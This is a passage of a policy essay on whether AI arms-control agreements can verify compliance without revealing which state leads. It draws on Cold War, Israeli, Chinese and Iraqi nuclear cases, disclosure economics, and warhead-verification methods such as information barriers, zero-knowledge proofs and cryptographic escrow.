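Khrushchev had known all along that he was behind, but in October 1961 he lost the chance to profit from American ignorance. One explanation of the Cuban missile crisis a year later starts from that loss. The September estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of Europe. These missiles could hit the United States from Cuba, so moving some there was a quick way to make up for the shortage of ICBMs. In a passage quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Khrushchev said that the missiles would have "equalized what the West likes to call 'the balance of power'".

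The same passage first gives another motive, protecting Cuba. The United States had backed an invasion by Cuban exiles in April 1961, and Moscow had reason to expect another. Khrushchev's defence minister had also complained to him about the American missiles in Turkey, just across the Black Sea. Garthoff, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, cautions that Khrushchev's memoir tells the story as he wanted people to remember it. The memoir dates the idea to a visit to Bulgaria in May 1962, seven months after Gilpatric spoke.

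Exposing the Soviet shortage of ICBMs probably contributed, but it is hard to show that it was necessary. The shortage itself would have given Khrushchev much the same incentive if Gilpatric had kept quiet. And if the myth of the missile gap helped put American missiles in Europe, the earlier ignorance is partly to blame. Washington had also learned more than who was ahead. The satellites had both counted and located the Soviet launchers, which were unprotected, so Soviet leaders could fear a first strike as well as a loss of face.

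Kennedy could have acted on the new estimate without announcing it, so the Cuban argument counts more against publicising a rival's weakness than against knowing about it. An AI agreement would rarely let a state keep such knowledge secret, because a rival that files a declaration of its chips and training runs knows exactly what it has revealed.

### The German bomb

The wartime race for the atomic bomb is a purer case of a phantom lead. Physicists who had fled fascist Europe urged the American government to investigate the bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. Germany had a nuclear research programme, but in 1942 its officials concluded that a weapon would not be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept the work small. The Allies learned how far behind Germany was only in late 1944, when an American intelligence team called Alsos read captured papers in Strasbourg.

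By then the Manhattan Project was close to success. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos once it was clear that there was no German bomb to deter. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. As with the missile gap, fear of a hidden rival did much to start the race, and learning the truth did not stop it. Learning it in 1942 might have made more difference, because the government had yet to build most of the factories, or it might have changed little, because the United States was also at war with Japan.

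### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, see a similar urgency in today's investment in AI. Their remedy is a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They reason that a state that built a superintelligence could dominate all the others if it kept control of the system, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable such a project before it is finished, through covert interference with the training, open cyberattack or, as a last resort, bombing the data centre. A state that expects this will not make the attempt. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, without any treaty.

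The threat of sabotage works only if each side can find the other's project, tell it apart from a data centre that serves customers, and judge how close it is to success. Each side must also know that the other is watching and prepared to act. Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to provide most of this knowledge, and they advise against trying to secure AI companies against a superpower's spies, partly because the attempt would raise the risk of escalation. They add that the threat gives states leverage to demand inspections. In time, AI systems might carry these out on site and report only whether a facility was creating dangerous new models.

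That last proposal would reveal little about who is ahead, but MAIM as a whole requires more information than a yes-or-no answer. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a superpower won't accept a large disadvantage in AI. A government can't tell whether it is that far behind without comparing its rival's progress with its own.

Several writers doubt that rivals can see this much. Kreps points out that AI lacks visible indicators such as missile counts, because the progress that matters is in data, private code and closed computing clusters. The decisive change might happen inside a known data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues' own scenario would make progress even harder to track. They fear that AI systems could take over AI research completely, and they suggest that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. At that rate, a spy's report that took a month to reach a decision-maker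 would miss ten months' worth of progress at the earlier pace.

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists concealing facilities among the ways a state could protect an AGI project from attack. The threat of sabotage therefore gives governments a reason to hide projects that must stay visible for MAIM to work. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that hiding them is impractical, since building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long. That is a good argument that the building is hard to hide, but a weaker one that the work inside it is.

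Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true, and that the victim of a covert attack may be unable to say who carried it out. Training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage for the saboteur because it helps hide the sabotage. But a government could also blame a rival for a fault in its own software.

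AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* raises a different objection. It argues that uncertainty about rivals' AI is likely to persist and that removing it could be dangerous. A nuclear-armed state that became sure it was losing, rightly or wrongly, might take extreme measures, possibly nuclear ones. When the Soviet Union's weakness came to light in 1961, it still had bombers, submarines and hundreds of missiles that could reach Europe. A state that was far behind in AI and falling further behind might feel that it had less to fall back on. Clear information may be reassuring when the gap is small, but when the gap is wide it could lead the weaker side to act before the gap grows further.

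### Reciprocal warning

Daley's reference case, in which states give notice of large training runs, is a milder way for rivals to keep each other informed. Nobody has to give up a capability or threaten sabotage. Each side gets time to prepare, and neither has to start an emergency programme at every rumour. Daley notes that a notice that arrives after a state has trained and copied the model is informative but too late to serve as a warning. He would therefore want monitoring during training runs, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and escalating penalties, such as stricter inspection or the loss of market access.

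He thinks the bargain is plausible if both states expect to go on developing AI, neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and being caught by surprise would do more harm than secrecy would do good. The last two conditions can fail for a state that is ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that responding to a surprise would mean a loss of 10 units for a state, that notice would prevent this loss, and that lasting dominance in AI would be worth 100 units.

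| The state's position | Chance that the rival surprises it | Value of being warned | Chance of lasting dominance lost by giving warning | Cost of giving warning | Does it sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50% | 5 | 2% | 2 | Yes |
| Ahead | 10% | 1 | 10% | 10 | No |
| Behind | 90% | 9 | 0% | 0 | Yes |

The leader has little to fear from the other side's runs, so it gains little from notice of them. The follower would learn from the leader's notices when to speed up, look for new suppliers or send more spies. With these numbers, the leader would sign only if it thought giving notice reduced its chance of lasting dominance by less than one percentage point. A leader that expected any advantage to fade within months might well think so, which is why Daley's argument depends so much on how long a lead would last. Bessent's statement that American laboratories must keep their lead suggests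 that Washington sees itself in the middle row.

The table understates the follower's risk because it leaves out what a state can lose by showing that it is behind. Khrushchev was behind in 1959 and would have lost a great deal from an honest exchange of missile numbers, because his claims were useful only while Americans believed them.

Governments also have to guess which row they are in. Two states that were unsure who was ahead might both sign, since both would fear a surprise and neither could count on winning. But a state that learned from the notices that it had a long lead would have a reason to withdraw. Negotiators would therefore probably have to agree on penalties for leaving, as well as for cheating, before the first notice was due.

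## The view that states should keep rivals guessing

A state that leads in AI and one that follows might both prefer strategic ambiguity, the leader because it is unwilling to give notice of its training runs and the follower because it is afraid to show how far behind it is.

A state that is behind hopes its rival will overestimate its capabilities. A rival that can't rule out a strong response may hesitate to attack or make harsh demands. Ambiguity also makes a weak state harder to exploit, since a rival can't easily target export controls without knowing what the state lacks.

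A state that is ahead worries that news of its lead will provoke a crash programme, theft or sabotage. Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure* that hiding a new military system delays an adversary's response. He adds that a partial disclosure can lead the adversary to spend money defending against something it only half understands.

### When secrecy pays

The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long study what they call clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once the enemy knows about them. For example, a technique for disabling missiles before launch may fail once the other side finds and repairs the flaw it relies on, whereas a new tank still works after the other side learns about it. But a capability that nobody knows about can't deter anyone, so a government has to choose between revealing it for political effect in peacetime and saving it for a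 war.

Most earlier scholars thought states had little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that revealing them can help a state when it and its rival expect to compete for a long time without fighting. Green and Long expect the choice to depend on how unique the capability is and how well the adversary could respond. A state should hide a capability that it couldn't replace and that the adversary could easily counter. It risks less by revealing one that it could duplicate, especially if the adversary would be slow to react.

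They test this on American efforts to track Soviet submarines. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at following the submarines that carried nuclear missiles, and American leaders kept this secret because the Soviet Union could respond by making its submarines quieter. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), an earlier essay by Green and Long, recounts that a spy ring eventually told Moscow, and Moscow responded. According to the essay, the United States needed years to recover part of the tracking ability it had lost.

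The Reagan administration made the opposite choice after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. It released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. Green and Long suggest it may have done so because listening to low-level voice traffic was a useful but hardly unique capability, and because the Soviet air defence forces would have resisted an expensive overhaul of their communications.

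A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let Moscow learn that American stealth aircraft were effective and apparently fed it false information about the technology. As late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. Holmes (2020) generalizes this to navies in *Article Review 145*, saying they can persuade foreigners that they could sink a ship at a given distance without releasing the missile's technical data.

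For AI, this is a better argument for hiding techniques than for hiding who is ahead. A cluster of 100,000 chips is like the tank, since it runs just as fast after a rival has counted the chips. A training method is more like the submarine-tracking technique, because a rival that learns it can copy it. However, the second part of Green and Long's test gives some states a reason to hide their chip numbers. If a country depends on imported chips, a rival worried by its chip count can tighten export controls, and may do this much faster than the country can build its own chip factories.

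### Israel and China

Israel is the best-known case of a strong state that benefits from ambiguity. It has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, and Cohen (2008), in *Israel*, reports estimates of its arsenal that range from fewer than 100 warheads to more than 200. Israel's military censors require journalists to credit "foreign sources" for every factual reference to the weapons.

Cohen explains the policy as a compromise between two lessons that Israelis drew from the Holocaust. One was that a small country without a formal ally needed a weapon of last resort. The other was that Israel must not bring about a nuclear Middle East, because a few bombs could destroy a country of its size. An open declaration would have put pressure on Arab governments to build their own bombs. In the 1960s Prime Minister Levi Eshkol therefore paid for the nuclear programme but forbade a full test, and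 promised that Israel would not be the first country to bring nuclear weapons into the Middle East.

In September 1969 his successor, Golda Meir, reached an understanding with President Nixon. Israel would not test its weapons, advertise them or threaten anyone with them, and the United States would tolerate them and stop pressing Israel to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The understanding still holds, although the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes the arsenal as the "world's worst-kept secret".

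So Israel's ambiguity can work without fooling anyone, because it gives other governments an excuse not to react to something they already believe. Ambiguity could be useful in AI too, because a government faces less pressure at home to respond to a rival's lead if it has only estimated that lead privately than if the rival has just announced it. Some important facts do remain hidden. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) notes that there is no authorised public information about Israel's nuclear posture.

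China has acknowledged its nuclear weapons since its first test in 1964 but has long refused to publish how many warheads it has. In 2020 Fu Cong, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, told a Russian newspaper that American hostility made some ambiguity necessary. The journalist Kinling Lo quotes him as saying that an effective nuclear strategy required "a certain degree of ambiguity in terms of its numbers". The underlying argument is that transparency favours the stronger side. A state with thousands of warheads can let others count them because no attack could destroy them all, while a state with a small force is safer if an attacker can't be sure how many it has to find.

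China keeps to this position in its first white paper on arms control in 20 years. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Beijing rejects the case for more openness about what its forces can do and where they are. Li (2016) judged, however, that China had made its nuclear policy and practices more transparent in the preceding years.

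China has even been fairly open about its rank. Arms Control Wonk (2005), an expert blog, quoted two Chinese specialists who called the country's arsenal the smallest among the five recognised nuclear powers, one of whom also called it the least sophisticated. China was willing to let others know that it was last, but not exactly how few weapons it had. A state that is behind in AI might likewise admit that it trails but hide the size of the gap.

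Ambiguity probably wouldn't protect such a state as well as it protects a small nuclear power. In a Carnegie Endowment volume on Chinese nuclear thinking, Guo Xiaobing writes that having nuclear weapons matters far more than their number, because a country that can retaliate at all can protect its core interests. Uncertainty about a few warheads is therefore enough to deter an attack. Nobody has identified a comparable amount of AI that would keep a country safe however far ahead its rival gets.

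Israel and China both hid the size of their arsenals, but neither had agreed to limit it. Israel stayed out of the NPT, and no treaty caps China's warheads. The 1969 understanding restricted what Israel did in public, so Washington could watch for tests and threats with its own intelligence and never had to count the weapons. An AI agreement could work similarly if it covered only visible acts, such as deploying a system in the armed forces, but it could not rule out a secret training run.

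### Iraq and the inspectors

Iraq did try to stay ambiguous while inspectors were checking its compliance. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required it to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. By 1997, inspectors had found the banned weapons and overseen their destruction, according to New Lines Magazine. Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspections.

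One explanation is that Saddam Hussein was bluffing so that Iran, which had fought Iraq from 1980 to 1988, would think he might still have the weapons. *Beware of Dog*, which draws on the FBI's interviews with him after his capture, finds that this could reconcile his behaviour with the fact that he didn't have them.

Gregory Koblentz, whose research Coe and Vaynman rely on, argues instead that Saddam was protecting himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. The Special Security Office hid the weapons programmes and also ran Saddam's bodyguard, so inspectors checking whether it still had weapons to hide would also learn how it protected him. Inspecting his palaces raised the same problem, because they were large enough to conceal a laboratory and he lived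 in them.

Koblentz's explanation has better evidence. Almost all the obstructed visits were to sites of this kind, whereas a leader who only wanted to look suspicious could have turned inspectors away anywhere. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. The evidence for the bluff comes largely from what Saddam said as a prisoner, when he may have wanted to sound like a cunning strategist rather than a man afraid of a coup. Even then, he told the FBI that inspectors would have shown Iran where to hit Iraq hardest, which fits a fear of leaks as well as it fits a bluff.

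Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, adds that Iraq's leaders had little to gain from honesty, because new admissions and continued denial both made sanctions less likely to end. Saddam also had trouble getting his subordinates to carry out his policy, so some of the confusion may not have been deliberate.

Whatever its cause, the doubt was harmful. Iraq had hidden much of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. After that, a lack of evidence did not reassure American analysts. Coe and Vaynman write that the intelligence agencies relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Senior officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign of guilt, although some analysts had suggested that Saddam might be worried about his own security.

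Coe and Vaynman are probably too confident in concluding that the war would not have happened if inspections had posed no threat to the regime. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into a security school, which thinks the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which thinks it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, proof of disarmament would have removed an argument for the war but perhaps not the motive. Inspectors had also returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles when the invasion began four months later.

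Iraq kept an innocent secret and a guilty one in the same buildings, so it could not protect the first without appearing to protect the second. Under an AI agreement, a government would have the same problem if it refused inspectors entry to a cluster because the cluster ran intelligence software.

### Why silence can give the answer away

The main theoretical objection to ambiguity comes from economics. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it. The seller with the best goods gains by proving it. Buyers then assume that any seller who stays silent has something worse, so the seller with the next best goods gains by proving it too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the seller with the worst goods has nothing to gain from disclosure, so buyers know that a silent seller is the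 worst one.

Suppose a state's AI can be at any of five levels, from 1 (weakest) to 5 (strongest), and a rival thinks all five are equally likely. The state knows its own level and can prove it without losing anything, but can't fake a proof. It benefits from being thought strong, so its payoff is the level the rival thinks it has. If it stays silent, the rival assumes its level is the average of the levels at which a state would stay silent.

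| Levels still silent | What the rival assumes | Levels that gain by proving themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

In the end, the rival learns the state's exact level even if the state says nothing. A weak state can therefore hide only while stronger states also have a reason to stay silent. Khrushchev could exaggerate his missile force partly because nobody expected him to let foreigners count it.

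The argument also creates a problem for designers of AI verification. Today a state that claims to have 100,000 advanced chips has few ways to prove it to a suspicious rival, so the rival learns little from a refusal to give a number. Trusted inspectors or tamper-proof equipment would make proof possible, and a refusal would then look like an admission. These tools could reduce ambiguity even if no treaty required states to publish a figure.

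### When silence holds

Unravelling depends on strict assumptions, and relaxing any of them can stop it. For example, proof may harm the state that provides it, because showing inspectors its cluster also exposes its engineering and location. If that loss is 1.2 units in the five-level example, a state at level 5 still gains by proving its level, ending up with 3.8 instead of 3. The average of the silent levels then falls to 2.5, so a state at level 4 also gains, ending up with 2.8. That lowers the average to 2, but a state at level 3 would end up with only 1.8 by proving its level, so states at levels 1 to 3 stay silent.

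The rival may also doubt that the state has any proof. A government might not know how many chips its private companies own, or might lack records that a foreigner would accept. Suppose a state at any level has an even chance of having no proof. The rival can't tell a state that is hiding a bad result from one that has no proof, so when it hears nothing it assumes a level of about 2.6. States with proof therefore reveal it if they are at level 3 or above and withhold it if they are at level 1 or 2.

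The assumption least likely to hold between military rivals is that being thought strong is always good. Suppose a rival that believes the state is at level 4 or 5 responds with a crash programme or attempted theft, leaving the state 3 units worse off. Proving level 5 would then be worth 2 and proving level 4 would be worth 1, while staying silent is worth 3. A state at level 3 would gain nothing by proving its level, and a state at either of the two lowest levels would lose by it. States at every level can therefore stay silent, and the rival learns nothing from their silence.

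So the objection is stronger when a state mainly wants to deter or impress than when it mainly fears a reaction. A leading AI power probably has both motives, and may want different audiences to believe different things.

### What AI companies hide and show

Private companies do most frontier AI development, and they need to impress customers and investors. This gives them a strong reason to show what their models can do, whatever their governments would prefer, but less reason to reveal how much compute they used. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months after it finished training the model, it published detailed test scores but did not disclose the model's size, hardware or training compute, citing competition and safety.

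In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. As with the stealth aircraft, rivals learned about the achievement but not how to copy it. They also learned that they could no longer reliably judge OpenAI's standing by the best public model.

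A small compute figure can help a company by making its engineers look efficient, as it did for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. The figure left out earlier research and experiments and did not give the company's total stock of chips, so it was of little help in estimating how large a training run DeepSeek could carry out. Because companies can choose which figures to publish, a missing compute number is not clear evidence of weakness.

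### Keeping compliance clear and standing vague

The kind of rule partly determines whether states could clearly prove compliance and still keep rivals unsure of their standing. Suppose the five levels stand for the largest training run a state can carry out, and the agreement sets its threshold between levels 3 and 4. Under a rule like Daley's, which permits large runs but requires notice of them, if states comply honestly, a state that gives notice shows that it is at level 4 or 5, and a state that never gives notice is probably at level 3 or below.

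Under a ban on runs above the threshold, every state that complies gives the same answer, so a state that could reach level 5 but holds back looks just like one that could never get past level 3. A ban therefore protects ambiguity better than a duty to give notice, but the leader has to give up much more. Inspectors would still have to search for undeclared clusters, and an inventory of a country's chips would show what that country could do.

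Negotiators could limit unravelling by forbidding inspectors to certify anything except compliance. A government could still boast about its chips, but the boast would be no more credible than it is now. The rule couldn't stop a strong state from proving its strength in other ways, such as releasing a better model.

After an unclear inspection result, a state would find it harder to keep rivals guessing about where it stands in AI. The inspectors would want to see more, and a state that refused would look guilty, as Iraq did. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which requests a state may refuse and what other evidence it must then offer.

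## The view that compliance can be proved without revealing standing

A state that wants to satisfy inspectors without showing rivals where it stands needs selective disclosure, which means revealing whether it has complied and as little else as possible. Much of the work on this comes from nuclear disarmament. A country that promises to dismantle a warhead has to show that the object in the container is a real warhead, since it could otherwise hand over a fake and keep the weapon. But inspectors who looked inside might learn how to build one.

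In warhead verification, the secret is the warhead's design, and the country may be willing to announce how many warheads it is giving up. Hiding who is ahead in AI means hiding quantities, so a method that works for a warhead may not work for a list of data centres.

### A red light or a green one

An information barrier takes a sensitive measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and shows the inspector only whether the object passed. Inspectors had already used simpler sensors on missiles under the INF Treaty when the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative. Between 1996 and 2002, they developed a way to use information barriers on plutonium from weapons programmes. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project from beginning to end, describes their choices in *The Trilateral Initiative*.

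The three parties first looked for an instrument that inspectors could use freely because it was incapable of picking up anything classified. They found none, so they settled on sensitive instruments behind a barrier, which would answer three questions about each sealed container:

- Does it hold plutonium?
- Is there at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as in American and Russian weapons?
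- Is there more plutonium than a minimum agreed for that facility?

A pass did not mean that the container held a warhead. The parties had considered having inspectors confirm that too, but decided it would raise far greater security concerns. By late 2001 they were close to a model agreement. The new administrations in Washington and Moscow were less interested, and the project ended in 2002 without either country putting any material under the system. The project's working group reported that it had found no technical obstacle, but its members had designed the system themselves.

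The barrier would have hidden the mass in each container, but inspectors could still have counted the containers. If a thousand containers had each passed a test for at least 2 kg, the inspectors would have known that the country had at least 2 tonnes. To hide a total, the parties would have to put the barrier around the whole store and ask one question about all of it.

Britain and Norway tested the idea in Norway in June 2009 by rehearsing the dismantling of an imaginary bomb, as they reported in *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2010). The Norwegians played the nuclear power and the British played the inspectors, so that Norway would not learn anything about real British weapons. A source of radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. The Norwegians took away phones and watches, issued numbered notepads, and read the inspectors' notes before letting them leave. An information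 barrier designed by both countries showed a green light if a container held the declared material and a red one if it did not, then deleted its data. Both prototypes of the barrier worked.

To trust such a light, the host has to be sure that the box behind it isn't recording secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that nobody has rigged it to show green. Each therefore wants to be the last to examine the box. In the exercise in Norway, inspectors could have taken most of the modules away for checking after use, but not the one that processed the data, which they had most reason to suspect. The exercise also left out authenticating the equipment that the host supplied. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, doubt that anyone can ever prove satisfactorily that an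 electronic barrier has no hidden functions.

A later exercise, held in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, revealed a different problem. The British played the hosts, with instructions to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. They gave the Norwegian inspectors no plans of the building. They also would not say how the container was made, so the inspectors could not judge whether someone could defeat its seals or fool the radiation detector. The inspectors left unsure how what they had seen fitted into the dismantling process. The two governments' second report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), concludes that the parties to a real agreement would have to exchange a lot of information, much of it about how the facilities operate.

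Inspectors can't rely on a green light until they know that the detector is pointing at the right object and that nothing has left by another door. For an AI agreement, explaining how a data centre fits into the rest of a country's computing might reveal more about that country's standing than the measurement itself. As a partial remedy, the report suggests that states work out why each fact is classified and share the less dangerous facts in confidence. It also says that the exercises let foreign inspectors into sensitive sites without compromising either country's security. By 2015 the team had tested the barrier on real plutonium but still called it a research tool.

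### Proving that two objects match

A fixed pass mark also lets a country work out exactly how much it can cheat. If containers pass at 2 kg, it can secretly remove everything above that. Template matching avoids this by comparing each object with one that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors then need to know only that two warheads are the same, not what is inside them.

Computer scientists had a tool for this comparison, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain it with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. Bob picks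 nine pairs and counts them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob checks that the two totals match. If her bags differ, she can cheat only by preparing a pair with the opposite difference, and there is a one-in-ten chance that Bob leaves that pair until last. Bob learns almost nothing about the bags from the totals because most of the marbles were already in the buckets.

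The three scientists set out a version for warheads in *Nature*, in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Neutrons take the place of marbles. A beam of them passes through the warhead to a bank of detectors, where it would normally leave an image of the classified interior. The inspection prevents this as follows:

1. The owner declares that several warheads are identical to a reference warhead. The two sides agree on the count that every detector would register with nothing in the way, say 1,200.
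2. The owner, working alone, prepares a set of detectors for each warhead and preloads them with a negative of the image. Where a genuine warhead would add 300 counts the owner preloads 900, and where it would add 700 the owner preloads 500.
3. The inspector chooses the angle and energy of the beam, and decides at random which set of detectors goes with which warhead.
4. The two sides expose the detectors and read them. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 1,200, so the inspector sees a blank image. A fake that adds 400 counts where 300 should appear produces 1,300 there.
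5. They repeat the test until the inspector is satisfied.

The owner could preload detectors to match a fake, but this would work only if the inspector put those detectors behind the fake rather than the reference warhead. With two objects, the chance of that is 50%. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. A failed attempt would also expose some of the owner's secrets, because a preload that doesn't match the object leaves a visible pattern.

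Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried this in a laboratory with stacks of aluminium and steel cubes. Their detectors held droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons strike them, which left no electronics to tamper with. A stack identical to the reference gave a flat result, as the theory predicts. The test easily detected stacks with a steel cube added or removed, and one with the pattern reversed. The evidence was weaker for a stack with one steel cube swapped for aluminium, where chance alone would produce so large a difference about 1% of the time. The experiment used one angle, one beam energy and no nuclear material, so it showed that the principle works but not that the method would catch a skilfully made fake warhead.

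Vavrek and colleagues point out that the original version is poor at telling some weapon materials from well-chosen substitutes. Their method, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a photon beam that responds to particular isotopes, which are variants of an element. The beam passes through the object and then through a foil whose composition the host keeps secret, so the signal mixes the two. In tests, the method could tell uranium plates, used as a mock warhead, from lead sheets of nearly the same weight per unit area. However, the inspector sees the mixed signal rather than only a yes or no, so the method is not strictly zero-knowledge.

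In the warhead inspection described in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, the inspector can work out the combined mass of the object and a secret filter, which sets an upper limit on the object's mass. The experimenters argue that adding a kilogram or two of plutonium to the filter makes this limit too loose to be useful. Under an AI agreement, a state could similarly hide a quantity by letting inspectors learn only that it is below a high limit.

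All of these comparisons depend on the reference object being genuine. If the inspectors accept a fake as the template, every identical fake will pass. Vavrek and colleagues suggest that inspectors could arrive unannounced at a randomly chosen launch site and take a warhead from a missile on active duty, but they regard the problem as unsolved. The same problem had made the Trilateral Initiative wary of templates.

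### Committing to a list and opening it slowly

A template shows that an object matches a description, but an agreement on AI would begin with a declaration of where the chips are. North Korea's nuclear programme presents the same difficulty. The United States has asked for a full list of sites at the start of any disarmament process, while North Korea fears that American planners would use such a list to choose bombing targets if the talks failed.

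*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that North Korea write the whole list at the outset but hand over only a cryptographic commitment to it, a short code that lets the state reveal the list later but not change it. The code is produced by a hash function, which turns any text into a code of fixed length. With a sound hash function, nobody can practically recover the text from the code or find another text with the same code. The state first adds a long random number to each entry, because otherwise a rival could compute the code for every plausible number of missiles, or chips, until one matched.

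The state can open entries separately if it arranges their codes in a tree. With four sites, it computes a code for each entry, combines the codes for sites 1 and 2 into one code and those for sites 3 and 4 into another, then combines these two into a top code, which it publishes. To open site 4 later, it releases that entry, the code for site 3 and the combined code for sites 1 and 2. Anyone can then recompute the top code and confirm that the entry was on the original list, without learning anything about the other three sites. An entry can also have layers, so that the state can reveal a site's location at one stage and its contents just before an inspection.

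The security of the escrow depends on the hash function, and researchers have broken older ones. They have found pairs of documents that share a code under SHA-1, a once-standard function. Such a pair would let a state swap one declaration for another. Philippe and colleagues recommend combining several functions, so that each side can include one it trusts. If someone learned to reverse a function, the published code could reveal an old declaration, though Philippe and colleagues know of no successful attack of this kind on the functions that the American standards agency recommends.

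### Forty data centres

Suppose a state commits to a list of 40 data centres, and four of the entries are false, perhaps because they understate the number of chips. Inspectors pick eight entries at random. The state opens them, and the inspectors visit those sites and always notice if an entry is false. The chance that they miss all four false entries is

(36/40) × (35/39) × … × (29/33) ≈ 0.39,

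so they find at least one with a probability of about 61%.

| Entries opened | Chance of finding a false entry if 4 are false | Chance if 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | 10% |
| 8 | 61% | 20% |
| 16 | 88% | 40% |
| 20 | 95% | 50% |

Random checks are good at exposing widespread lying but can easily miss a single lie, and in AI one large data centre might matter more than all the others. An auditor would normally check the biggest items first, but inspectors can't do that while the sizes are hidden.

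The figures also assume that the state doesn't choose which entries to open. Philippe and colleagues accept that North Korea might prefer to set the order itself. A state that did so could leave its four false entries until last, and inspectors would find nothing wrong at the first 36 sites. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2025), describes a way to make the selection without either side choosing. In its example, a state that limits its missiles unilaterally uses a public random number generator to decide which silos to show empty to satellites.

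But a rival can also use a random sample meant for catching lies to estimate totals. If the eight data centres inspected average 25,000 chips each, a rival can multiply by the country's 40 data centres and estimate that it has a million chips. The estimate could be well off if a few sites hold most of the chips, but it would improve with every round of inspections.

A rival can also learn from the length of the list, since 40 entries would mean 40 data centres. Philippe and colleagues solve this by laying a grid over the map of North Korea, with points about a mile apart, and giving each point an entry. That makes 151,200 entries, of which they expect only 100 to 200 to describe a site. The rest are commitments to the statement that nothing is there, and an outsider can't tell the two kinds apart.

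These dummy entries hide the number of data centres on the day the state publishes its code, but random inspection gradually reveals it. Suppose the state with 40 data centres adds 960 dummies to make 1,000 entries. Inspectors who open eight at random now have only about a 3% chance of catching one of the four false entries. To get back to 61%, they would have to open 208, and about eight of those would be real. From that, a rival could estimate that the full list contains about 40 real data centres, give or take a dozen. So inspectors cannot have a good chance of catching false entries without learning roughly how many sites there are.

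Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, combine cryptographic commitments with zero-knowledge proofs so that a state can show it is within a treaty's limits while keeping the details of its warheads confidential. A state that has committed to 40 chip counts could likewise prove that they add up to less than an agreed cap without revealing any of them. Its rival would learn only that the total was below the cap.

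The proof only checks the list, though, so it would still work if a state wrote 10,000 for a site that holds 50,000 chips. Someone has to compare the entry with the site, and a human inspector would learn the count. The parties could instead have a device count the chips, compare the result with the hidden entry and show only a green or red light. Combining the proof with such a device comes closest to proving compliance without revealing standing, but the parties would again have to decide whether to trust the device. Adapting this approach to AI chips, which can do many kinds of work, raises further problems.

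### The site that is not on the list

An information barrier measures the containers a state presents, a template comparison tests the objects it submits, and a proof about a committed list covers what it wrote down. None of them can find a data centre that the state kept out of the process.

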